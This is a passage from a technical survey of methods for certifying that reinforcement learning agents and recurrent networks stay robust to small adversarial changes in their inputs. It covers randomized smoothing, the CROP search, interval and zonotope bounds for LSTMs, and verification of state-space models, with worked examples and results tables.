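Without an attack, the agent goes to A and earns 10. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 cannot change the decision in A but can change the first decision, which sends the agent to B. There the attacker can also change the second decision, and the agent earns 1. Someone who checked only the unattacked episode would find one of its two actions certified and would never examine B.

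A high certified rate therefore guarantees little by itself. At BankHeist's rate of 98.4 per cent, about 16 decisions in a 1,000-decision episode are uncertified. If each of those allows two actions and the rate stays the same on every path, there are 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, possible episodes. At RoadRunner's 47.5 per cent, just 100 decisions allow about 5 × 10¹⁵. Chance events add more, because they can lead to states that did not arise in the 50 episodes used to measure the rate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that certifying a return was impossible for most tasks. Two papers from the following year presented ways around the problem, though only under restrictive conditions.

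### Searching the possible episodes

Wu and colleagues follow the branches that an attacker could open up. They begin by smoothing the agent. At each step, the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ to 10,000 copies of its observation, averages the resulting Q-values, and takes the action with the highest average. An attack that is small compared with σ barely moves this cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot change the averages much. If the Q-values lie between V_min and V_max, and the two highest averages are Q₁ and Q₂, no attack with an ℓ2 size below

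r = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min))]

can change the action. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With Q-values from 0 to 10, averages of 8 and 6, and σ = 0.1, the radius r is 0.05 × (0.842 − 0.253), or about 0.029. More noise raises the first factor but tends to pull the averages together. If σ = 0.3 brought them to 7.2 and 6.8, r would fall to 0.017. Unlike interval bounds, the formula doesn't depend on what happens inside the network.

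In Pong, the certified radius is largest when the ball flies towards the agent, because one action is then clearly best. It is small when the ball flies away and nearly any action will do, so a small radius often occurs where the choice of action matters little. The timed attack of Lin and colleagues selects frames in which the agent strongly prefers one action, and changing the action in those frames likely takes the largest perturbation.

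The same formula gives a radius for every other action if that action's average replaces Q₂. The search, called CROP-LoRE, uses these radii as follows:

1. Play the episode without an attack. At every state, store each alternative action in a queue with the radius at which it becomes possible.
2. Raise the budget to the smallest radius in the queue.
3. Return to that state, take the alternative action and follow every path from there that the budget allows. Add the remaining alternatives to the queue.
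4. Record the lowest return found so far as the guarantee for this budget, and go back to step 2.

In the small game above, the search would guarantee a return of 10 for budgets below 0.3 and a return of 1 for budgets of 0.3 or more. If the best action in B were certain up to 0.5, the guarantee at a budget of 0.4 would be 8. The certificate can still hold when an attack changes an action, as long as the search has explored what follows from that action.

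The search gives an absolute lower bound on the return, apart from sampling error, and the bound holds against attackers who adapt during the episode. But the environment must be deterministic, with a fixed start state and few actions, and the search must be able to go back to earlier states. Wu and colleagues limited the search to 200 steps in Atari games and ten in the two smaller tasks, and it took from a few hours to five days. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

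CROP guaranteed that an agent trained with RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, would score at least 2 points in 200 steps of Freeway when an attack could change each observation by up to 1.2 in ℓ2 norm. For changes of up to 1.5, it guaranteed at least 1 point. In Pong, the search gave useful guarantees only for a narrow range of small attacks. The results may differ because the player in Freeway crosses a road, so moving forward is usually right whatever the screen shows.

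PGD often lowered the return exactly to the certified level, so the guarantee cannot be improved in those cases. Some agents that scored the same under PGD had very different certificates.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because Wu and colleagues allow a 5 per cent chance of error at every state open to attack. With 20 such states, the whole result holds with a confidence of only 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. They expect few such states because real attackers can usually alter only a limited number of steps, but under the threat model the attacker can alter all of them. Cutting the chance of error at each state to 0.0005 per cent would solve this, keeping the total below 5 per cent for 10,000 states while only doubling the allowance for sampling error.

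The other weakness is that CROP's certificates apply to games without randomness. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent in such a game could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen, which would make it immune to any observation attack. They added randomness to their Atari games to rule this out.

Smoothing is also slow. Each decision took 10,000 runs of the network, which lasted 2 to 9 seconds on the graphics cards of the time, far too long for a game in progress.

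### Adding noise to every observation

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, needs only one run of the network per decision. The agent adds fresh random noise to each new observation and acts on the result without averaging. It may take different actions under attack, since the guarantee concerns only the outcome of the episode. If the noisy agent reaches some goal, such as winning, with a probability of at least p when nobody attacks it, then under any attack it reaches the goal with a probability of at least

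Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

B limits the total change over the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared ℓ2 sizes of the individual changes. The attacker can spread the changes evenly or concentrate them at the moments that matter. With p = 0.95 and σ = 0.2, the agent is guaranteed at least a 74 per cent chance of winning when B = 0.2, and at least 36 per cent when B = 0.4.

The same formula is used for image classifiers, but the proof for classifiers does not apply to agents. Against a classifier, the attacker chooses a change before the noise is drawn, so the noisy attacked images have the same bell-shaped distribution as the clean ones, shifted by a fixed distance. An agent's actions, however, reveal something about its noise. If a Pong agent moves up, the attacker may infer that the noise made the ball look higher and choose the next change accordingly. The attacked observations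 then no longer follow a shifted copy of the clean distribution.

Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting in this way cannot push the probability below the formula's limit. They first show that for every attacker who chooses at random, some deterministic attacker does at least as much damage. Then they work backwards from the last step. Once the earlier steps are fixed, the remaining noise is spread equally in all directions, so only the total size of the remaining changes affects the worst case. They can therefore move all of the remaining budget one step earlier. Repeating this puts the whole budget on a single number in the first observation, where the attack is again a simple shift of a bell curve. They also construct a one-step game in which an attacker reaches the limit exactly, so improving the formula would require assumptions about the game.

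Wu and colleagues have a similar certificate, CROP-GRE, for agents that act on one noisy observation, but they warn that it does not hold against adaptive attackers. Its formula for the median return is the same as that of Kumar and colleagues, except that ε√H replaces B, where ε is the budget in each of H steps. The proof by Kumar and colleagues therefore appears to show that CROP-GRE also holds against adaptive attackers.

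To certify an average score, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of reaching each possible score and add up the results. Suppose an agent scores at least 1 point with probability 0.99 and at least 2 points, the maximum, with probability 0.9, for an average of 1.89. With B = σ, these probabilities can fall no lower than 0.908 and 0.611, so the average cannot fall below 1.52. A follow-up, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), uses optimisation to search for the lowest average return directly, without treating each score separately.

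The theorem makes no assumption about the policy or the environment, so it covers continuous actions, games of chance and agents with memory. A layer-by-layer bound for an agent with memory would have to follow the hidden state through every time step. Applying the theorem requires many test episodes. Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 per agent to estimate its results without an attack, which takes about an hour for one-round Pong and almost four hours for 250 steps of Freeway.

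In one-round Pong and in pole balancing, the smoothed agent's guaranteed score under any attack was higher than an ordinary agent's measured score under one particular attack. The ordinary agent's score was easy to beat because the attack had lowered it so much. An attack on the smoothed agents did far less harm than the certificate allows for, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

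The certificate was useless for a full 21-point game of Pong. The formula covers the worst case, in which one disturbance ruins everything that follows, but each round of Pong starts almost afresh. To disturb each of 21 rounds as much as a single round, an attacker needs a budget √21, or about 4.6, times as large. Keeping the same guarantee would then take 4.6 times as much noise, and the agent cannot play well with that much noise.

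### Certified budgets beside attack budgets

CROP's budgets for Freeway are large compared with the perturbations the attacks use. Changing every value by one brightness level has an ℓ2 size of √d/255, where d is the number of values. That is 0.33 for an 84 × 84 frame and 1.25 for a full-colour Atari screen. The guarantee of 1 point at a budget of 1.5 covers both.

Policy smoothing compares less well because its budget covers the whole episode. The table converts some attacks from earlier sections into episode totals, assuming the attacker changes every value by the full ε at every step and alters each new Pong frame once. The last column gives the least noise that would still guarantee a 50 per cent chance of success. It assumes success in all 10,000 test episodes, the best possible result, which establishes p = 0.9997 with 95 per cent confidence.

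| Attack | Steps | Total size B | Noise needed (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD on Pong, ε = 0.0002 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| FGSM on Pong, ε = 0.001 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| One brightness level on Pong, ε = 1/255 | 100 | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| PA-AD on the robot Ant, ε = 0.15 | 1,000 | 50 | 15 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of 0.96 would hide the image. Convex relaxation works much better against attacks of one brightness level in Pong, where it certified every action of an agent that played perfectly. Policy smoothing is more useful against an attacker who can alter only a few frames, since changing one frame by a full brightness level uses only 0.33 of the budget.

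For Ant, the noise would have to be about 15 times the normal variation of each sensor reading. CROP's search cannot be used instead, because it needs a finite list of actions and Ant's motor commands are continuous. For continuous control, Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation to bound how far an attack could move a robot's action. These bounds were a few times smaller for their smoothness-trained agents than for ordinary ones, but they do not guarantee a minimum return.

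## Verifying recurrent networks

Policy smoothing applies to agents with memory but requires them to act on noisy observations. The alternative is to bound the hidden state from step to step. Interval bounds and linear relaxations work for a memoryless agent with a few layers. In an unrolled recurrent network, however, any looseness in the bounds at one step carries into the next, where the same weights can enlarge it again.

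### How slack compounds

Suppose that a hidden state consists of two numbers and that every step turns it by 45 degrees around the origin:

new h₁ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, new h₂ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2.

An attacker can move each number by up to 0.01 at the start. After one step, interval bounds give each number a half-width of (0.01 + 0.01)/√2, or about 0.014, and every further step multiplies the half-width by √2.

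| Steps | Half-width of the interval bound | Largest true change in either number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

After one step, the possible states form a square standing on one corner. Even the smallest box around this square has corners containing states that cannot occur. The next step turns those corners outwards, so the next box has to be larger to enclose them, even though neither of the state's two numbers ever moves by more than 0.014. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

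Interval bounds can grow even when the true errors fade. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which each step turns the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by 15 per cent and adds a new input with an error of up to ε. These errors never move the state by more than about 4.7ε, but the interval bound reaches 13ε after ten steps and about 22,700ε after 50. They also construct an LSTM with two hidden units whose true changes stay proportional to ε. Its interval bounds eventually grow to a width of at least 0.94, however small ε is, which is almost half of the range from −1 to 1.

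### Putting planes around the gates

LSTMs add a second difficulty, because their gates multiply one uncertain number by another. Suppose that the forget gate f lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the old cell content c between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval arithmetic puts their product between 0.32 and 0.72 and discards how it depends on f and c. Two planes keep that information. For all f and c in these ranges,

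0.8f + 0.4c − 0.32 ≤ f·c ≤ 0.8f + 0.6c − 0.48.

These planes are never more than 0.08 apart, while the interval is 0.40 wide. As in other linear relaxations, shared terms can then cancel. But the product is a curved surface, so planes always leave some slack. An LSTM has three such products per hidden unit at every step.

In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) use planes to compute what they describe as the first guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks. A real gate is an S-shaped function of its input, so they search for each plane by gradient descent. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each curve with a line and each product with a plane, until they have bounds on the output that are linear in the inputs. A binary search finds the largest ε at which the correct label is still guaranteed to have the highest score.

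They tested this on handwritten digits, cut into strips that the network reads one at a time. The table gives average results for LSTMs with 32 hidden units when the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε.

| Strips | Certified ε | ε at which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.315 |

The true limit lies between the two columns. The ratio between them grows from 13 with four strips to 32 with 14, so the certificate is less informative for longer sequences. Ko and colleagues set the attack to favour success over a small change, which may account for part of the gap. On 16 graphics cards, computing the bounds for 1,000 images took about four hours with four strips and a day with 14.

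### Tighter bounds in less time

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find the planes faster with a tool called Prover. To put a plane below a gate product, it works as follows:

1. It samples 100 points on the product's surface and uses linear programming to fit a plane below them as closely as possible.
2. The plane may still cut through the surface between the samples. Prover calculates the largest such error exactly and lowers the plane by that amount.
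3. It repeats this with samples from four smaller parts of the region, which gives five valid planes.
4. It mixes the five planes and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to improve the final proof.

The last step helps because the planes that fit each product best may not give the best result for the whole network. In a worked example with one LSTM cell, the best single planes gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the correct output's lead, which does not rule out a wrong output. The mixed planes raised the bound to 0.01, so the correct output must stay ahead.

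The next table gives the percentage of 100 digits that Prover certified when every pixel could change by up to 0.01. The times are for mixed planes.

| Strips | Hidden units | LSTM layers | Single planes | Mixed planes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89 | 91 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65 | 95 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95 | 95 | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56 | 63 | 32.1 |

Lengthening the sequence from four to seven strips lowered the certified share from 91 to 63 per cent, whereas quadrupling the hidden units increased the running time but did not lower the share. In a separate test, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image to find the largest change it could certify to the first of seven strips. Prover took 348 seconds with mixed planes and 65 with single ones, and both versions certified larger changes than POPQORN.

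Ryou and colleagues also certified speech classifiers. For spoken digits, they used two LSTM layers of 32 units, which processed about 15 frames per recording. With single planes, they certified 86 per cent of recordings against changes of −90 decibels and 70 per cent against changes of −80 decibels. These shares fell to 61 and 20 per cent when they used intervals instead of planes to bound the squares and logarithms in the audio preprocessing. On a harder task with 35 spoken words and two layers of 50 units, they certified 75 per cent at −110 decibels and 46 per cent at −100 with mixed planes.

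These changes are extremely small. At −100 decibels, the change is a hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak, less than the smallest step in 16-bit audio. Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech needed changes averaging −31 decibels, about 2,800 times as large, although it targeted a different model and had a harder goal.

### Keeping track of shared errors

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) avoids wrapping by tracking which errors the hidden numbers share. In the rotating example, the attacker's changes are h₁ = 0.01e₁ and h₂ = 0.01e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. After two steps, h₁ = −0.01e₂ and h₂ = 0.01e₁. Both still have a half-width of 0.01, whereas the interval bound has doubled. A set of states described this way is called a zonotope. Each activation function or gate product adds a new unknown to cover its approximation error. *Cert-RNN* also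 derives formulas for the planes, which removes the need to search for them.

The comparison of Cert-RNN with POPQORN used LSTMs with 32 hidden units and allowed changes to only one step of the sequence. The reported times are presumably totals for all 1,000 test inputs, since the last test would have taken almost 19 years at 9,851 minutes per input.

| Task | Steps | POPQORN, certified ε | Minutes | Cert-RNN, certified ε | Minutes |
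|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 0.0152 | 47 | 0.0187 | 3 |
| Digits | 2 | 0.0147 | 150 | 0.0176 | 8 |
| Digits | 4 | 0.0093 | 552 | 0.0095 | 29 |
| Digits | 7 | 0.0054 | 1,523 | 0.0056 | 91 |
| Movie reviews | about 22 words | not run | – | 0.0080 | 2,464 |
| Malicious web addresses | about 48 characters | not run | – | 0.0097 | 9,851 |

Cert-RNN was 17 to 19 times as fast on the digits. Its certified ε was 23 per cent larger with one step, where the network is not really recurrent, but only 2 to 4 per cent larger with four or seven steps. Tracking shared errors therefore did not prevent the loss of precision as steps were added, probably because every gate product adds a new error.

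For reviews, ε limits how much each of the 100 numbers in a word's embedding can change. A limit of 0.008 is almost certainly too small to cover replacing one word with another.

Du and colleagues also used Cert-RNN to compare defences. For a simple recurrent network that detects toxic comments, the average certified ε was 0.0205 without a defence, 0.0258 after training on FGSM examples, 0.0238 after training on PGD examples and 0.0416 after training with interval bounds. They conclude that FGSM and PGD training add little provable robustness. However, another table in the same paper lists 0.0332 for the undefended network, in which case both kinds of adversarial training would have lowered the certified ε. A network can also have a low certified ε only because it is hard to analyse, as with the PGD-trained SA-DQN agent in Pong.

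### One bound for every step

All three methods unroll the network, so longer sequences take more computation to verify. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) instead look for an invariant, a statement about the network's memory that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

One example is a network with a single memory value m, which starts at 0. At each step, the network takes an input x between −3 and 3 and replaces m with max(0, m + x). The proposed invariant is that m is at most 3(t − 1) before step t. This holds at step 1, when m is 0. If it holds before step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds before step t + 1. The output therefore cannot exceed 15 in five steps. The proof needs only one copy of the network, with t as an extra input.

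A suitable invariant can be hard to find. The proposed limit on m may be false if it grows too slowly, or true but too weak to prove anything useful if it grows too fast. A binary search can find the right rate when there is only one memory value. When there are several, changing one limit can invalidate another, so Jacoby and colleagues use an optimisation program to choose all the limits together.

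In their main test, Jacoby and colleagues used six networks that identified which of 20 people was speaking. Each had about 220 neurons but only two, four or eight memory values per recurrent layer. They ran 2,850 queries with 2 to 20 steps and ε = 0.01, and proved the network robust in 67 per cent of them. The other queries were inconclusive, so the networks may or may not be vulnerable in those cases. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes.

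The proofs do not establish full robustness, because each query checked only whether a change to the input could make the second most likely speaker overtake the first. A change might still make one of the other 18 speakers overtake the first. Each input was also the same at every step, unlike real speech.

The method's main advantage is that it can handle long sequences. On a smaller network, it took 2.5 seconds on a 180-step query, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. But the method allows only limits that grow linearly over time, and these become too loose when the memory stops growing. Such limits would also fail for the rotating state, whose natural invariant is a circle. Jacoby and colleagues did not apply the method to LSTMs.

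### Agents in a loop with their environment

Because an agent's actions affect its later observations, a proof about its behaviour over time also needs a model of its environment. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) unroll the agent and its environment together for a fixed number of steps. This lets them check statements about behaviour over time, such as whether a robot always reaches its target within ten steps. Their agents use ReLUs, for which the method is sound and complete, meaning that its proofs are valid and that, given enough time, it always either proves a statement or shows that it is false.

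Exact answers like these take a lot of computation. The tool that computes them failed to finish the 180-step query in 24 hours, even though that query did not include an environment. Its implementation also limited the comparison to a network with one hidden layer.

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) improved the encoding for fixed horizons and added a sound method for properties that must hold forever. The environment in this setting may do any of several things at each step, so it could represent an observation attack by choosing the error in what the agent sees. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended the approach to teams of agents and to state-space models. The extended approach still requires piecewise-linear networks, such as those that use ReLUs,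 which excludes the gate products of an LSTM.

None of these methods is practical for verifying the robot agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with an LSTM against a learned adversary. POPQORN, Prover and Cert-RNN can bound an LSTM's outputs, but they don't model the environment in which the agent acts. The methods that do are limited to other kinds of network. Policy smoothing can handle both the LSTM and the environment, but it would require far too much noise for a robot.

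Another option is to verify something simpler than the network. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) describes how to extract a policy from a trained recurrent network and check it against a model of the task. If the check fails, the result can guide changes to the extracted policy or further training of the network. The guarantee holds for the extracted policy, so the agent has to use that policy instead of the network to benefit.

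A third approach accepts a small chance of error. Bounds often include hidden states that no real history could produce. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead samples histories by running the policy and estimates, with high confidence, how often the agent misbehaves in hidden states that can occur. The estimate depends on how well the training histories cover the possible ones and on a learned classifier that labels hidden states as feasible or infeasible. An attacker may cause histories that are rare in normal use, so a low estimated rate of misbehaviour does not rule out a successful attack.

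### State-space models

Some recurrent designs avoid wrapping. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor between 0 and 1, so the state never rotates. Xie and Alanwar proved that interval bounds for such layers lose precision only when computing each step's factors and inputs, not when carrying the state forward.

The tests used movie-review classifiers with two layers of width 64 and placed up to 4,096 words of licence text before each review. For Mamba and two similar designs, the bounds were loose from the start, but their looseness hardly changed between 256 and 4,096 words. For tiny changes, the bounds allowed for 508 to 178,000 times as much damage as the network's gradients indicated. In a state-space model whose state does rotate, interval bounds were too loose by a factor of more than 10⁶⁵ even without the extra text. Replacing the interval boxes with disks reduced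 this factor to between 5,000 and 6,000.

Interval bounds fail quickly on trained LSTMs and GRUs. Xie and Alanwar allowed a change to only one word and measured the largest ε they could certify with these bounds. When the word was 16 steps before the end, the certified ε was at most about a ten-thousandth of its value for the last word. At 128 steps or more, they could certify nothing. The word's true influence faded in a typical review, but the interval bounds grew by 17 to 130 per cent per step. For most reviews, zonotopes with up to 2,048 error terms kept the certified ε to at least a tenth of its value for the last word, for up to 128 steps in the GRU and 512 in the LSTM.

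When an attacker could replace any word with one of up to eight synonyms, Xie and Alanwar could not certify any reviews for normally trained networks. Training with interval bounds helped, but training on short texts can make the bounds look tight by making the network's memory update slowly, without making the network safer on long texts. For example, if a number in the network's hidden state moves 0.1 per cent of the way towards its input at each step, and the input is uncertain by 1, the number is uncertain by only 0.095 after 100 steps, but its uncertainty eventually approaches 1.

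Xie and Alanwar added a training penalty that covers any number of repetitions of the preceding text. They also limited the networks' memory to about 512 words. A simplified GRU then classified 83.7 per cent of reviews correctly, and they certified 72.2 per cent of reviews however often the preceding text was repeated. The same training was less reliable for Mamba, whose accuracy fell below 78 per cent in two of three runs.

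Part of this robustness comes from forgetting. After 4,096 words of neutral text, the networks with limited memory retained no detectable trace of an earlier review. In a separate task that required memory, only a longer memory limit of 2,048 words preserved both the certificates and most of the networks' ability to retain information.

### Distance from networks in use

The largest LSTM in these tests is Ryou and colleagues' classifier of human movements, which has four layers of 256 units and processes up to six seconds of sensor data. Its size is closer to practical scale than its input length is. DeepSpeech processes 50 frames per second, so a three-second phrase takes 150 steps, ten times as many as each spoken digit that Prover certified. An episode for the simulated robot Ant has 1,000 steps.

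The gap is wider for language models. Xie and Alanwar's certified networks have two layers of width 64, while the largest of the original Mamba language models has 64 layers of width 2,560. The certificates also cover only repetitions of a given passage. When Xie and Alanwar allowed preceding text of any length, with each word drawn from a set of eight neutral words, they could not certify any reviews.
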